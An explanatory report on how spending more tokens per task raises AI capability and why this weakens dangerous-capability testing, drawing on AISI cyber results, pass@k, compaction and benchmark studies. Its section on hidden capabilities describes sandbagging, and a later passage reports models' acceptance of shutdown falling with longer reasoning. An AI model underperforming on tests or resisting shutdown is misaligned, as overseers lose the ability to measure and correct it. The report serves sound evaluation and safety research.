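# When AI capability grows with the money spent on a task: what it means for safety testing

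## What it means for a model's capability to depend on spending

An AI model can do harder tasks when its user spends more on each one. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, estimated the size of this effect for hacking tasks, which it grades by how long a skilled person would take to do them. It limited spending by capping the number of tokens a model could use on each task. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word, and developers charge for a model's use by the token. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of success on tasks about two hours long. With a cap of 50 million on the same tests, the estimate rose to about 14 hours.

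This measure is usually called a time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A sevenfold difference in time horizon makes it harder to judge whether a model is safe to release, especially since the larger cap is not very expensive. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from joint work with the testing company Irregular in March 2026, reports that attempts under the 50-million cap cost around $10 on average, and that the most expensive cost less than $60.

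### Training, inference and runs

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In post-training, developers use feedback and rewards to shape how it answers and reasons. The computation used in both stages is training compute, and the developer pays for it before anyone uses the model. Inference compute, which much of the literature calls test-time compute, is the computation used to run the finished model on a task, and somebody pays for it each time the model runs.

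*Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, compares increasing a model's compute to getting better work out of an employee. It likens more training compute to more years of education, and more inference compute to more time to finish the job.

Up to a point, inference compute can substitute for pre-training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) estimates that using ten times the inference compute on a task often helps as much as three to ten times the pre-training compute would. This estimate predates current models and varies a lot by task, so the numbers are only a rough guide. More important for safety testing, the essay also concludes that users with more money can buy better answers. When nearly all the compute went into training, rich and poor users got much the same model.

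Most of the tests discussed here involve agents, meaning models that act as well as answer. A model by itself only produces text. Software called a scaffold gives it tools, some memory and a working loop. In this loop, the model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and returns the output, and the model reads that output and writes the next command. One attempt at one task is called a run. It ends when the model succeeds, gives up or reaches a limit the tester has set on tokens, steps, time or money. A limit on tokens is called a token budget, and testers commonly count everything toward it, including what the model reads and its intermediate reasoning. The scaffold typically feeds the record of earlier steps back in at each new step, so the count grows far faster than the amount of new text, and a single run can use tens of millions of tokens.

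In December 2026 AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had hardened against intrusion and in which it had planted no route to the goal. It gave the models only an objective. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, and its median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The slower GPT-6 Astra also succeeded every time, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. AISI added that a bigger budget, a better scaffold or a human steering the agent could all improve these results. Testers call the effort to get a model's best performance elicitation, and spending more is part of it.

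### How the idea became central

Game-playing programs had long played better when they searched further ahead before each move. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who earlier built poker programs, begins with this point in his lecture slides, *RL for LLMs*. He recalls that a query to ChatGPT without reasoning cost less than a cent, and that it was unclear how to spend more usefully. One could collect many answers to the same question and take the most common one, but the gain flattened out before a hundred answers.

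The change came on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a model that it had trained to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) carried a chart with two panels. Both showed o1's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students. In one panel accuracy rose with the compute spent on training by trial and reward, and in the other it rose with the compute spent on answering. The announcement also reported what happened when o1 produced more answers to each problem:

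| Way of answering the 2024 AIME | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, an earlier model without this training | 12% |
| o1, one answer per problem | 74% |
| o1, commonest of 64 answers | 83% |
| o1, best of 1,000 answers as ranked by a learned scoring function | 93% |

The chart is easy to misread because its horizontal axis is logarithmic. Each step to the right multiplies the compute by a constant factor, so a straight line means that each equal gain in accuracy requires a larger multiple of the original compute. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten times the compute adds ten points. The next ten points then require a hundred times the original compute, and the ten after that require a thousand times. ARC Prize, which runs a well-known set of reasoning puzzles, read the chart the same way, and found that o1 took 70 hours on 400 of its puzzles, while GPT-4o took 30 minutes.

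Forethought was unimpressed by this. Brute force would also be expected to make costs grow exponentially, and OpenAI had left the numbers off the compute axis, so outsiders could not tell how much better than brute force o1 was. Its successor, o3, did well on ARC Prize's puzzles, but the most expensive setting cost about $3,000 for a task that an untrained person would do for $3. Forethought's criticism seems fair as a complaint about hype, but it matters less for safety testing. An attacker may be willing to pay a very high price for a single success, so a tester who stops spending where ordinary customers would stop learns little about that attacker.

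Since then, runs have become much longer. According to Brown, they took seconds for o1, minutes for o3, and hours for the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and they take days or weeks with current scaffolds. For a while, the extra time often did not help. AISI describes older models that lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned badly over long stretches. Larger budgets mostly added cost without improving results, so it made sense to save money with small caps. AISI and Irregular found that larger budgets began to help in cyber tasks with the frontier models of November 2025 and after.

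In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) suggests that early reasoning models such as o1 stopped improving once they had reasoned for about as long as they ever had on one task in training. If that limit was 100,000 tokens, a million would have been wasted. Some newer models keep improving well past anything they met in training. He calls this compute extrapolation and expects it to make dangerous-capability testing much harder. His case is partly inference, because outsiders cannot see how much compute developers use per task in training, but the pattern he describes does appear in measurements. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks, using 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and all four kept improving over the whole range. Their gains at most kept pace with the logarithm of the compute, and later fell behind it.

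### What a dangerous-capability test is for

A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Because testers can't let a model build a real weapon, they use proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins chosen so that a model that fails them could not manage the real thing. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe, notes that a developer can show that a model has a dangerous ability by demonstrating it, but to show that the model lacks one, the developer can only argue from the model's failures.

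In what writers on AI safety call an inability argument, testers conclude that a model cannot do a harmful thing because it failed proxy tasks that anyone capable of the harmful thing could do. The argument also requires that the testers got the best out of the model. It is attractive because it does not depend on safeguards. If a model could not help with a weapon even without them, it hardly matters whether its refusals hold up against a clever user. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) observed that developers were then relying primarily on such arguments to suggest that their systems could not cause catastrophic harm. Many developers' policies apply the same reasoning through capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the policy requires extra safeguards. If a model scores below the threshold, the developer can wait to add them.

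So any conclusion drawn from a low score depends on premises that can each fail. *Declare and Justify* (2024), which asks developers to state their assumptions openly, notes that an AI system might reach the harmful result by a route that doesn't involve the proxy tasks. It also asks how anyone could establish that elicitation was adequate when there may be methods the testers don't know about.

Spending matters because of that premise about getting the best out of the model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares a test with a modest budget and a single chance to answer to examining a human expert under severe time pressure. An expert who fails such an exam may only have needed more time. AISI gives a hypothetical case in which a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which could be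 enough for it to cross a threshold.

How much elicitation is enough depends on whom the tester is worried about. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) accepts limited effort when the threat comes from unsophisticated people and asks for a thorough search when it comes from more sophisticated ones. Brown thinks current practice falls far short of this. He calls safety evaluations "broken" because they typically cost less than $100 to run, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million on inference. His lower figure is slightly out of date, since the Zero Energy runs cost more than $100 each, but the gap to $10 million has barely narrowed.

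### Three ways a capability can stay hidden

An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time on Zero Energy. A result like this may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that it has the ability but the test did not bring it out, which can happen for three different reasons.

The run may have stopped too early, with the budget running out while the model was making progress or before it could recover from a wrong turn. AISI found that in cyber and software work, the tokens an agent needs grow with the time a person would need, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. These are often the tasks a safety tester cares about most. The remedy is to spend more and plot success against the budget, which gives a capability curve. If the curve is still rising where the test ends, the score is only a lower bound. If it has reached a plateau, where a larger budget no longer noticeably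 raises success, the tester has some reason to think that more money would not have helped.

A model may also fail because the setup around it is poor. The scaffold might lack a tool that the task requires, allow too few steps, or handle memory badly. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. For some of the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested, the limit was 200,000 tokens, while the budgets in their main experiment ran from 5 to 30 million tokens. Their scaffold therefore replaced older parts of the record with a summary whenever the record grew too long. Without a method like this, a long run gets stuck at the limit however much budget remains. The remedy is better tools, prompts and scaffolds, and sometimes further training on the kind of task in question.

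The third possibility is that the model withheld the ability. It may have refused, as developers train models to do with dangerous requests. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that AISI had the cyber safeguards disabled for Zero Energy, so a refusal by those safeguards could not be mistaken for a lack of skill. Alternatively, the model may have been sandbagging, which means performing below its ability in a test, either because somebody trained it to or of its own accord. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) treats this as a basic weakness of dangerous-capability tests, all of which assume that the model is performing as well as it can. Allowing more tokens does not help if the model declines the task in its first reply. Testers need a version without the safeguards, and they can check for sandbagging by seeing whether a little extra training makes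 the missing ability appear.

Runs that stop too early are the main subject from here on, but the other two problems still matter because either can flatten a capability curve and make the model appear to have reached its limit. AISI encountered this in its own results. Comparing models under the same type of scaffold suggested that the ability to use a large budget depends at least partly on the model, but AISI and Irregular could not say precisely how much of the gain came from the model rather than the scaffold.

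## How extra compute turns into solved tasks

A larger budget helps only if the model can use it productively. A user can let the model reason longer before it answers, act for longer, or submit again after a failure. The user can also start many separate runs or have several agents work together. These methods fail for different reasons, so what a flat capability curve means depends on which methods the test allowed.

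### Longer reasoning

Extra reasoning lets a model notice a mistake or try another approach before it answers. *s1* (2025), an early attempt to control how long a model reasons, reached 57% on the 2024 AIME with about 7,320 tokens of reasoning. The gains eventually flattened, or stopped because the model had filled its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

Accuracy can fall once reasoning passes some length. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes the usual curve as an upside-down U. Some of the evidence for this is weak because it doesn't separate the effect of length from the difficulty of the problem. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), a model answered competition mathematics problems with no set length. It got 71.9% right when it used fewer than 4,000 tokens and 44.7% right when it used more than 12,000. Hard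 problems take longer and also go wrong more often, so this gap doesn't show that the model would have done better by thinking less.

Comparing short and long reasoning on the same questions gives better evidence. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison. Inverse scaling means that accuracy falls as the model reasons for longer. One of the paper's tasks tells the model that it has an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. When Claude Opus 4 was asked to reason for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. It fell to about 80% when the distraction was irrelevant Python code.

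The researchers also let models choose the length of their answers, took five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. When a question contained five distractions, DeepSeek R1 was right about 70% of the time in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest. This drop did not appear when the researchers set the length, so part of the reason may be that a confused model writes more.

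Another task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. A few solved examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to provoke failures, and they found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests. OpenAI's o3 improved with longer reasoning on the version with Python code. The models they tested are also more than a year old. Inverse scaling is therefore real but limited in range, and on some other tasks extra reasoning does very little. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on what people in a story believe and found that proprietary models scored about the same at every level of effort. An open model, Qwen3-8B, did better with reasoning capped at 1,500 tokens than with no reasoning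 or no cap.

A user can always choose to spend less, so the relevant result for safety testing is the best one at any budget up to the most the user can afford, even if a larger budget gives a worse result. It is harder to know when to stop a model's reasoning within a single answer. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) interrupted models after each step of reasoning and made them answer immediately. Stopping at the first correct answer would have raised accuracy by up to 21%, but that requires knowing the correct answer, and asking so many times also gives a model many chances to guess. As evidence against guessing as the explanation, Caldarella and colleagues found that models lost a correct answer more often on open questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where lucky guesses should be easier. Most of the models they tested were small and open,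 so the size of the effect in frontier models is uncertain.

Longer reasoning can change a model's stated attitudes as well as its accuracy. When Gema and colleagues asked models how they felt about being switched off, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted it fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning got longer. For o3, the share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%. Answers to most of the other safety questions showed little or no trend.

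### Longer runs with a summarised history

McFadyen and colleagues used compaction, which replaces the older parts of a long record with a model-written summary. They triggered it at 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest context window among their models. *Slipstream* (2026) describes compaction as routine in long runs and notes that scaffolds begin it early because models often get worse before the window is full.

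After compaction, the agent depends on what the summary includes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, measured the loss in performance on 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They paused a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through and had a model cut the history to a tenth of its length. The agent then continued with only as many actions as the original run had needed to finish. It completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5.

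The loss from cutting an agent's history depended on where the agent stored its progress. In web research, the findings exist only in the history, and success fell from 52.9% after an early cut to 34.6% after a late one. In programming, success rose from 64.0% to 86.1%, because much of the work was already in the code by the late cut. An agent given the three-quarters-finished code and no history still solved 71.9% of the programming tasks.

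Agents tended to repeat old work until they ran out of actions when a summary left something out, and to stop too soon when it presented a tentative finding as settled. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found a similar distortion by sampling an agent's next action 24 times, once with recent events in full and once with the same events folded into the summary. Its experiments could not fully separate missing information from information the agent had but used badly.

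Chen and colleagues deliberately made the test hard. Their programming histories averaged only 8,800 tokens, which no current scaffold would need to shorten, and a few of the tasks would presumably have failed on a fourth attempt anyway. Ordinary compaction probably loses less. Still, *CompactionRL* (2026) reports that changing only the model that writes the summaries makes a large difference to final success. A capability curve for very long runs therefore depends partly on the quality of the summaries, and if it flattens, a better summariser might make it rise again.

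### Repeated submission

Many tests end the run after one answer. If a test allows more, the model can submit an answer, learn from the response, and try again while it can still see its earlier attempts. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions in a run. They told the model whether each answer was right in one condition, and only that the answer had been saved in the other.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, resubmission raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions, because a model told often enough that it is wrong can reach the right option by elimination. The 9.3-point figure is still generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even though neither the model nor a user would have known which one. When the researchers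 scored only the first or last answer, success rates without feedback fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, models often found a good answer and then moved away from it.

Repeated submission also stops helping when the model keeps giving the same answer. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run once three answers in a row meant the same thing, and without feedback 98% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam ended this way. A larger token budget would have changed almost nothing there, because those runs ended before using up the existing one. On TerminalBench, where models work at a command line and see the output of what they try, about a third of the runs without feedback used the whole budget.

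### Independent runs

Separate runs start from the same point and know nothing of one another. They can all go on at once, which saves time, although Noam Brown notes that this uses compute less efficiently than one long chain of reasoning. If the model's chance of solving a particular task in one run is p, its chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success, called pass@k, is therefore

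pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each run has a 2% chance of solving a task, the chance that at least one of 100 runs succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A test that tried the task once would nearly always record a failure. An attacker would need an average of 50 runs per success. At $10 a run, roughly what AISI and Irregular paid under their 50-million-token cap, those runs would cost $500.

Putting a model's average score on a suite of tasks into the same formula can give a badly wrong result. Suppose a model averages 2% because it has a 20% chance of solving each task in one tenth of the suite and no chance on the others. With more runs, it will soon solve that tenth, but it will never solve the rest.

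| Runs per task | Every task has a 2% chance | 10% of tasks have a 20% chance, the rest none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |

A one-run test would give these two models the same score. A safety tester would want to treat them very differently, because with a modest budget the first can solve nearly every task in the suite, while the second still solves only a tenth of them. Using the average in the formula overstates what repetition will achieve whenever tasks differ in difficulty.

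Testers avoid the error by computing pass@k for each task and then averaging over the tasks. If a task had N runs and C of them succeeded, the usual estimate is the chance that k runs picked at random from the N include at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

With one success in ten runs, for example, pass@5 is 50%, because five runs picked at random from the ten have an even chance of including the successful one. The simpler formula, applied to the observed success rate of 10%, gives 41%, and it underestimates pass@5 on average. Neither method helps with a task that the model never solved, since the true success rate after zero successes in ten runs could be zero or several per cent.

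### Why the curves look smooth

The standard measurements of repeated sampling come from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). They drew up to 10,000 answers per problem in mathematics and programming, and up to 250 attempts per task on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs to fix. One open model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250. Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one answer and 7.1% with 10,000. These models are now old, but the pattern is still useful.

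Plotted against the number of attempts, many of the results followed a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in attempts had a predictable effect. In the form that Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, use, the law is

−log(average pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

where a and b are constants for a given model and set of tasks. Once the model solves most tasks, the left-hand side is close to the share of tasks still unsolved. If b were 0.3, ten times as many attempts would cut that share in half.

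On any single task, the failure rate should fall exponentially with repeated attempts, much faster than the average across a suite does. A task with a 50% chance of being solved on each attempt has less than one chance in a thousand of remaining unsolved after ten. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this fast decline on individual problems, using a family of small models on 128 mathematics questions, and traced the slow decline of the average to differences in difficulty. In a suite of tasks with success chances of 10%, 1% and 0.1% per attempt, most of the first group would be solved after tens of attempts, the second after hundreds and the third after thousands. Each tenfold increase in spending reaches the next group, and with many levels of difficulty the steps merge into a smooth curve.

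If tasks' chances of being solved on a single attempt are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), or about 9% after ten attempts and 1% after a hundred. This is a power law with b = 1, even though each task's own chance of remaining unsolved falls exponentially with k. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, in general, b depends on how many tasks have chances close to zero. The average follows the power law if the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1) and, under mild conditions, only if it is.

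A smooth curve of tasks solved against attempts does not show that the model is steadily getting better at each task. The far end of the curve also depends on the tasks the model is least likely to solve, and a few runs per task reveal almost nothing about those. If a model has no chance of solving a task, more attempts will not help. None of the Pythia models that Brown and colleagues tested on competitive programming solved any problems in 10,000 attempts. They tentatively attribute this to how little code the models were trained on.

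### Recognising a success

A successful attempt among 10,000 is of little use unless the model or its user can identify it. A verifier is anything they can use to check whether an attempt worked, such as a set of tests for code or a program that checks each step of a formal proof.

Brown and colleagues measured how much extra attempts help without a reliable way to check answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of mathematics problems in 100 attempts at each, and to 98.4% in 10,000. The researchers then chose a single answer to each problem without the answer key, either by voting (taking the most common answer) or by using a model trained to score answers. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Voting does help at first. In an example from Noam Brown's lecture, it raised the score of a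 model called Minerva on a mathematics test from 33.6% to 50.3%. But voting can't select a correct answer that the model gives only once in a thousand attempts, because other answers are more common.

Pass@k uses the answer key as a perfect verifier, so the figure applies to a real user only if that user can also recognise a success. Hackers often can, because an intrusion either gains access or does not. AISI finds that compute helps most where an agent can run code or test whether an exploit works. It helps little where feedback is weak or absent. Someone seeking advice on a laboratory procedure may have to try each suggestion in the lab, which could take weeks and prove little if it fails, so pass@100 is a poor guide to how much the model helps them.

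Real verifiers also make mistakes, and more attempts produce more of them. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds and the verifier wrongly accepts 1% of failures, then out of 10,000 attempts it will pass about 10 real successes and 100 false ones. Verifiers can also reject correct solutions. Brown and colleagues ran the test suites of 122 programming problems on solutions known to be correct, and for 35 of the problems some of those solutions failed.

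### Tasks that remember failure

The formula for pass@k also assumes that every run starts from the same position. Some real tasks allow this. A person looking for a flaw in a program can run a copy on their own machine and restore it after each failure, without the program's owner finding out. Other tasks change when an attempt fails. Defenders of a live network may notice the intruder and block their way in, the target of a fraud may become suspicious, and a failed experiment may use up material that is hard to replace.

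Suppose that each attempt in the earlier example still has a 2% chance of success, but each failure now carries a 10% risk of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. The chance of ever succeeding is then 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10), or about 17%, however much the attacker spends. If the first failure always gets the attacker shut out, the chance stays at 2%.

Tests usually keep attempts independent of one another. For example, McFadyen and colleagues gave every run on TerminalBench its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, so that one run's failures did not affect another. Such a test measures the risk fairly for tasks that an attacker can restart, but it overstates the risk from repeated attempts on a single alert target. But an attacker may be able to rehearse on a copy of the target first. A criminal who doesn't care which company they attack can also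 move to another after each failure, which restores most of the advantage of starting afresh.

### Several agents working together

A user can also divide one task among several agents that exchange messages. This can save time and lets each agent concentrate on one part, but each agent sees only some of what the others know, and the messages use tokens. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, keeping the tools, prompts and total compute the same.

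The results varied widely with the type of work. On financial analysis, which splits easily into separate questions, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than the single agent, in relative terms. On a planning game in which each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%. Teams also tended to bring no benefit where a single agent already scored above about 45%, because there was less room to improve and coordination still added overhead.

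Checking made a large difference here too. Kim and colleagues estimate that individual mistakes were amplified 17.2 times when agents worked separately and the system simply combined their outputs, but 4.4 times when a coordinator examined the work first. Their statistical model accounts for only about 37% of the variation in performance, so it is more useful for choosing between kinds of team than for predicting a score.

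Because the total compute was fixed, each agent in a larger team had less of it, and Kim and colleagues attribute part of the loss on tasks with many tools to agents having too few tokens left. A user with plenty of money could give every agent as much compute as the single agent had. The poor results on planning are therefore a reason to be careful about how a limited budget is spent, but they do not set an upper limit on what a well-funded team of agents could do.

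## What has been measured when budgets are raised

Much of the direct evidence on larger budgets comes from hacking tests. In a study they published in March 2026, AISI and Irregular each tested models on a subset of their private cyber tasks, with far larger budgets than such tests usually allow. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one pass through the scaffold's loop of command and output. AISI used compaction to keep long runs going, and Irregular did something similar. They tested models from November 2025 alongside earlier ones to see whether newer models made better use of the larger budgets.

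Both groups of models improved with a larger budget, and the newer ones improved more. The average success rate in AISI's tests rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. The models first succeeded at about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models.

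AISI and Irregular had enough runs to show this effect but too few to estimate success rates precisely, so their curves could shift with more data. Eight per cent is also a small number of tasks, and would be about six of the 71 in the suite that AISI used in later work. The study covered only hacking, so they left open whether the result would hold in other fields.

### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

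McFadyen and colleagues at AISI studied that question in June 2026. They tested three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Every model used the same scaffold and attempted each task ten times, five with feedback on whether its answers were right and five without.

They also reused AISI's data from two cyber tests in which the models always learned when they had succeeded. One is a suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden string of text. Ten models attempted it with a cap of 50 million tokens. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which five models attempted with a cap of 100 million tokens.

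To measure what ordinary tests miss, the researchers needed to know what budget is usual, but 42 of the 61 published sources they checked gave no token limit. TerminalBench limits time, and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, limits turns, so for these two the researchers counted how many tokens their own runs had used when they reached the published limit. The table gives the gain in percentage points from the top of the usual range to the cap, averaged over the six models. The last column gives that gain per tenfold increase in budget.

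| Benchmark | Top of usual range (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | about 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | about 6 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | about 1 |
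| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | about 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that models have little left to gain on the two software benchmarks from budgets above the usual ones. This seems right for SWE-Bench Pro, but the gain on TerminalBench is small mainly because they raised the budget by only about a third. Relative to its size, that increase helped nearly as much as the one on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving when they reached the cap.

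The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are large but uncertain, presumably because the models differed so much. The FrontierMath subset also has only 12 problems, each worth about 8 points, so the average gain is between one and two problems. Some of these problems may have been in the newer models' training data. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without.

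### Why AISI also reports a gain of 25%

AISI's later post on the same research, *More compute, more capability*, reports that performance on two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, rose by about 25% as the budget grew from 1 million tokens to 10 million. The table shows a smaller gain because the models had already made most of that improvement by the paper's starting budgets of 7.3 million and 16 million tokens, which are the top of what published tests allow.

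Which figure is more useful depends on the budgets that published tests allow, and these vary widely. Turn limits in SWE-Bench Pro tests range from 50 to 250, which McFadyen and colleagues convert to between 473,000 and 16 million tokens. TerminalBench sets a time limit for each task, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, which they put at 932,000 to 7.3 million tokens. Half the tasks have a limit of 15 minutes or less, so a typical task's budget is much nearer the bottom of that range. The paper's 1.3 points therefore probably understates what an ordinary TerminalBench test misses. The post's 25% may be closer, but AISI does not specify whether it means percentage points or a relative increase, and the figure combines two benchmarks that behave differently.

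### What newer models gain from a larger budget

A newer model could score higher at a large budget because it solves tasks older models cannot, because it solves the same tasks more consistently, or because it needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, reliability and efficiency. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two independent runs solved it, so a single lucky success was not enough. They measured reliability and efficiency only on these tasks. For a task of average difficulty, they estimated how each of the three changed from the oldest model to the newest.

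| Benchmark | Tasks within reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Output tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | +49 | +22 | 75% fewer |
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | 33% fewer |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | 49% fewer |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | 19% fewer |

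The efficiency figures may be too low, because newer models solve harder tasks, which tend to need more tokens. To check, the researchers repeated the analysis on tasks that every model could solve. The saving on the capture-the-flag tasks fell to 60%, and the overall pattern stayed the same.

These results mean that a tester who keeps the same cap from year to year will miss some of the improvement in newer models. A fixed cap captures gains in efficiency, because a more efficient model fits more work into it. But newer models can also solve hard tasks that take long runs, and the cap cuts those runs off. The problem varies by benchmark. Newer models gained clearly more from each tenfold increase in budget on the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but there was little sign of this on the other three benchmarks. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their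 predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues used the same data to compare serial and parallel spending: one long run against ten runs a tenth as long, with the same total budget. They counted a task as solved if any run solved it. At the full cap, the ten short runs did better on all five benchmarks. Success rose from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench, but by only 6.3 points on TerminalBench and 2.8 on the other two.

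Running the model several times brought large gains on the benchmarks where a single run rarely used its full budget, often because the model began repeating itself. A fresh start may lead it to a different answer. Long tasks favor a single long run, since a shorter one may end before making progress. Ten runs overtook one at a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench, 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam, and at least 23 million on SWE-Bench Pro.

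The HealthBench gain is probably too high. A language model graded the answers, and its scores typically differed by 0.24 from those of two stronger models, on a scale where the pass mark was 0.38. One pass in ten runs counts as a success, so a wrongly high score can turn a failure into a success, while a wrongly low score often changes nothing. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because they go up about as often as down, but that would be true of an average, not of this measure. The problem is negligible for Humanity's Last Exam, where the grader wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers.

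Newer models gained less from splitting the budget across several runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. A tester who runs a hard task many times with a small cap on each run may therefore underestimate the newest models in particular.

### Time horizons and the pace of progress

Raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened AISI's time horizon from about 2 hours to 14, and it also made AI seem to improve faster. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, says that the best models' horizon on cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, an estimate AISI made in February with the smaller cap. When AISI later compared the two caps on models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute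 finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the doubling times in this comparison as 40 to 50 days with the larger cap and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one.

A larger budget makes the trend steeper because it lengthens newer models' horizons by a larger factor than older models'. If it multiplied every model's horizon by seven, all the estimates would be higher but would double just as often. The apparent pace of AI progress therefore depends partly on the budget the tester chose.

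The exact figures are less certain than the direction. In May, the longest task in AISI's suite would have taken a person 12 hours, and only six tasks were estimated at eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation. AISI said in May that without the small cap, success rates were too high for it to calculate horizons. It also reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful Anthropic model, solved all six of the longest tasks every time within 2.5 million tokens. That result is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 2 hours for the best models at that budget. The later analysis may cover different models, but the estimates clearly depend a good deal on the choice of models and the fitting method.

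AISI's finding that longer tasks need more tokens is based on 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. For each task, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens, regardless of model. The number of tokens grew with the time the task takes a person, roughly following a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. At an exponent of 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens, and at 0.7 it needs about 1.6 times as many.

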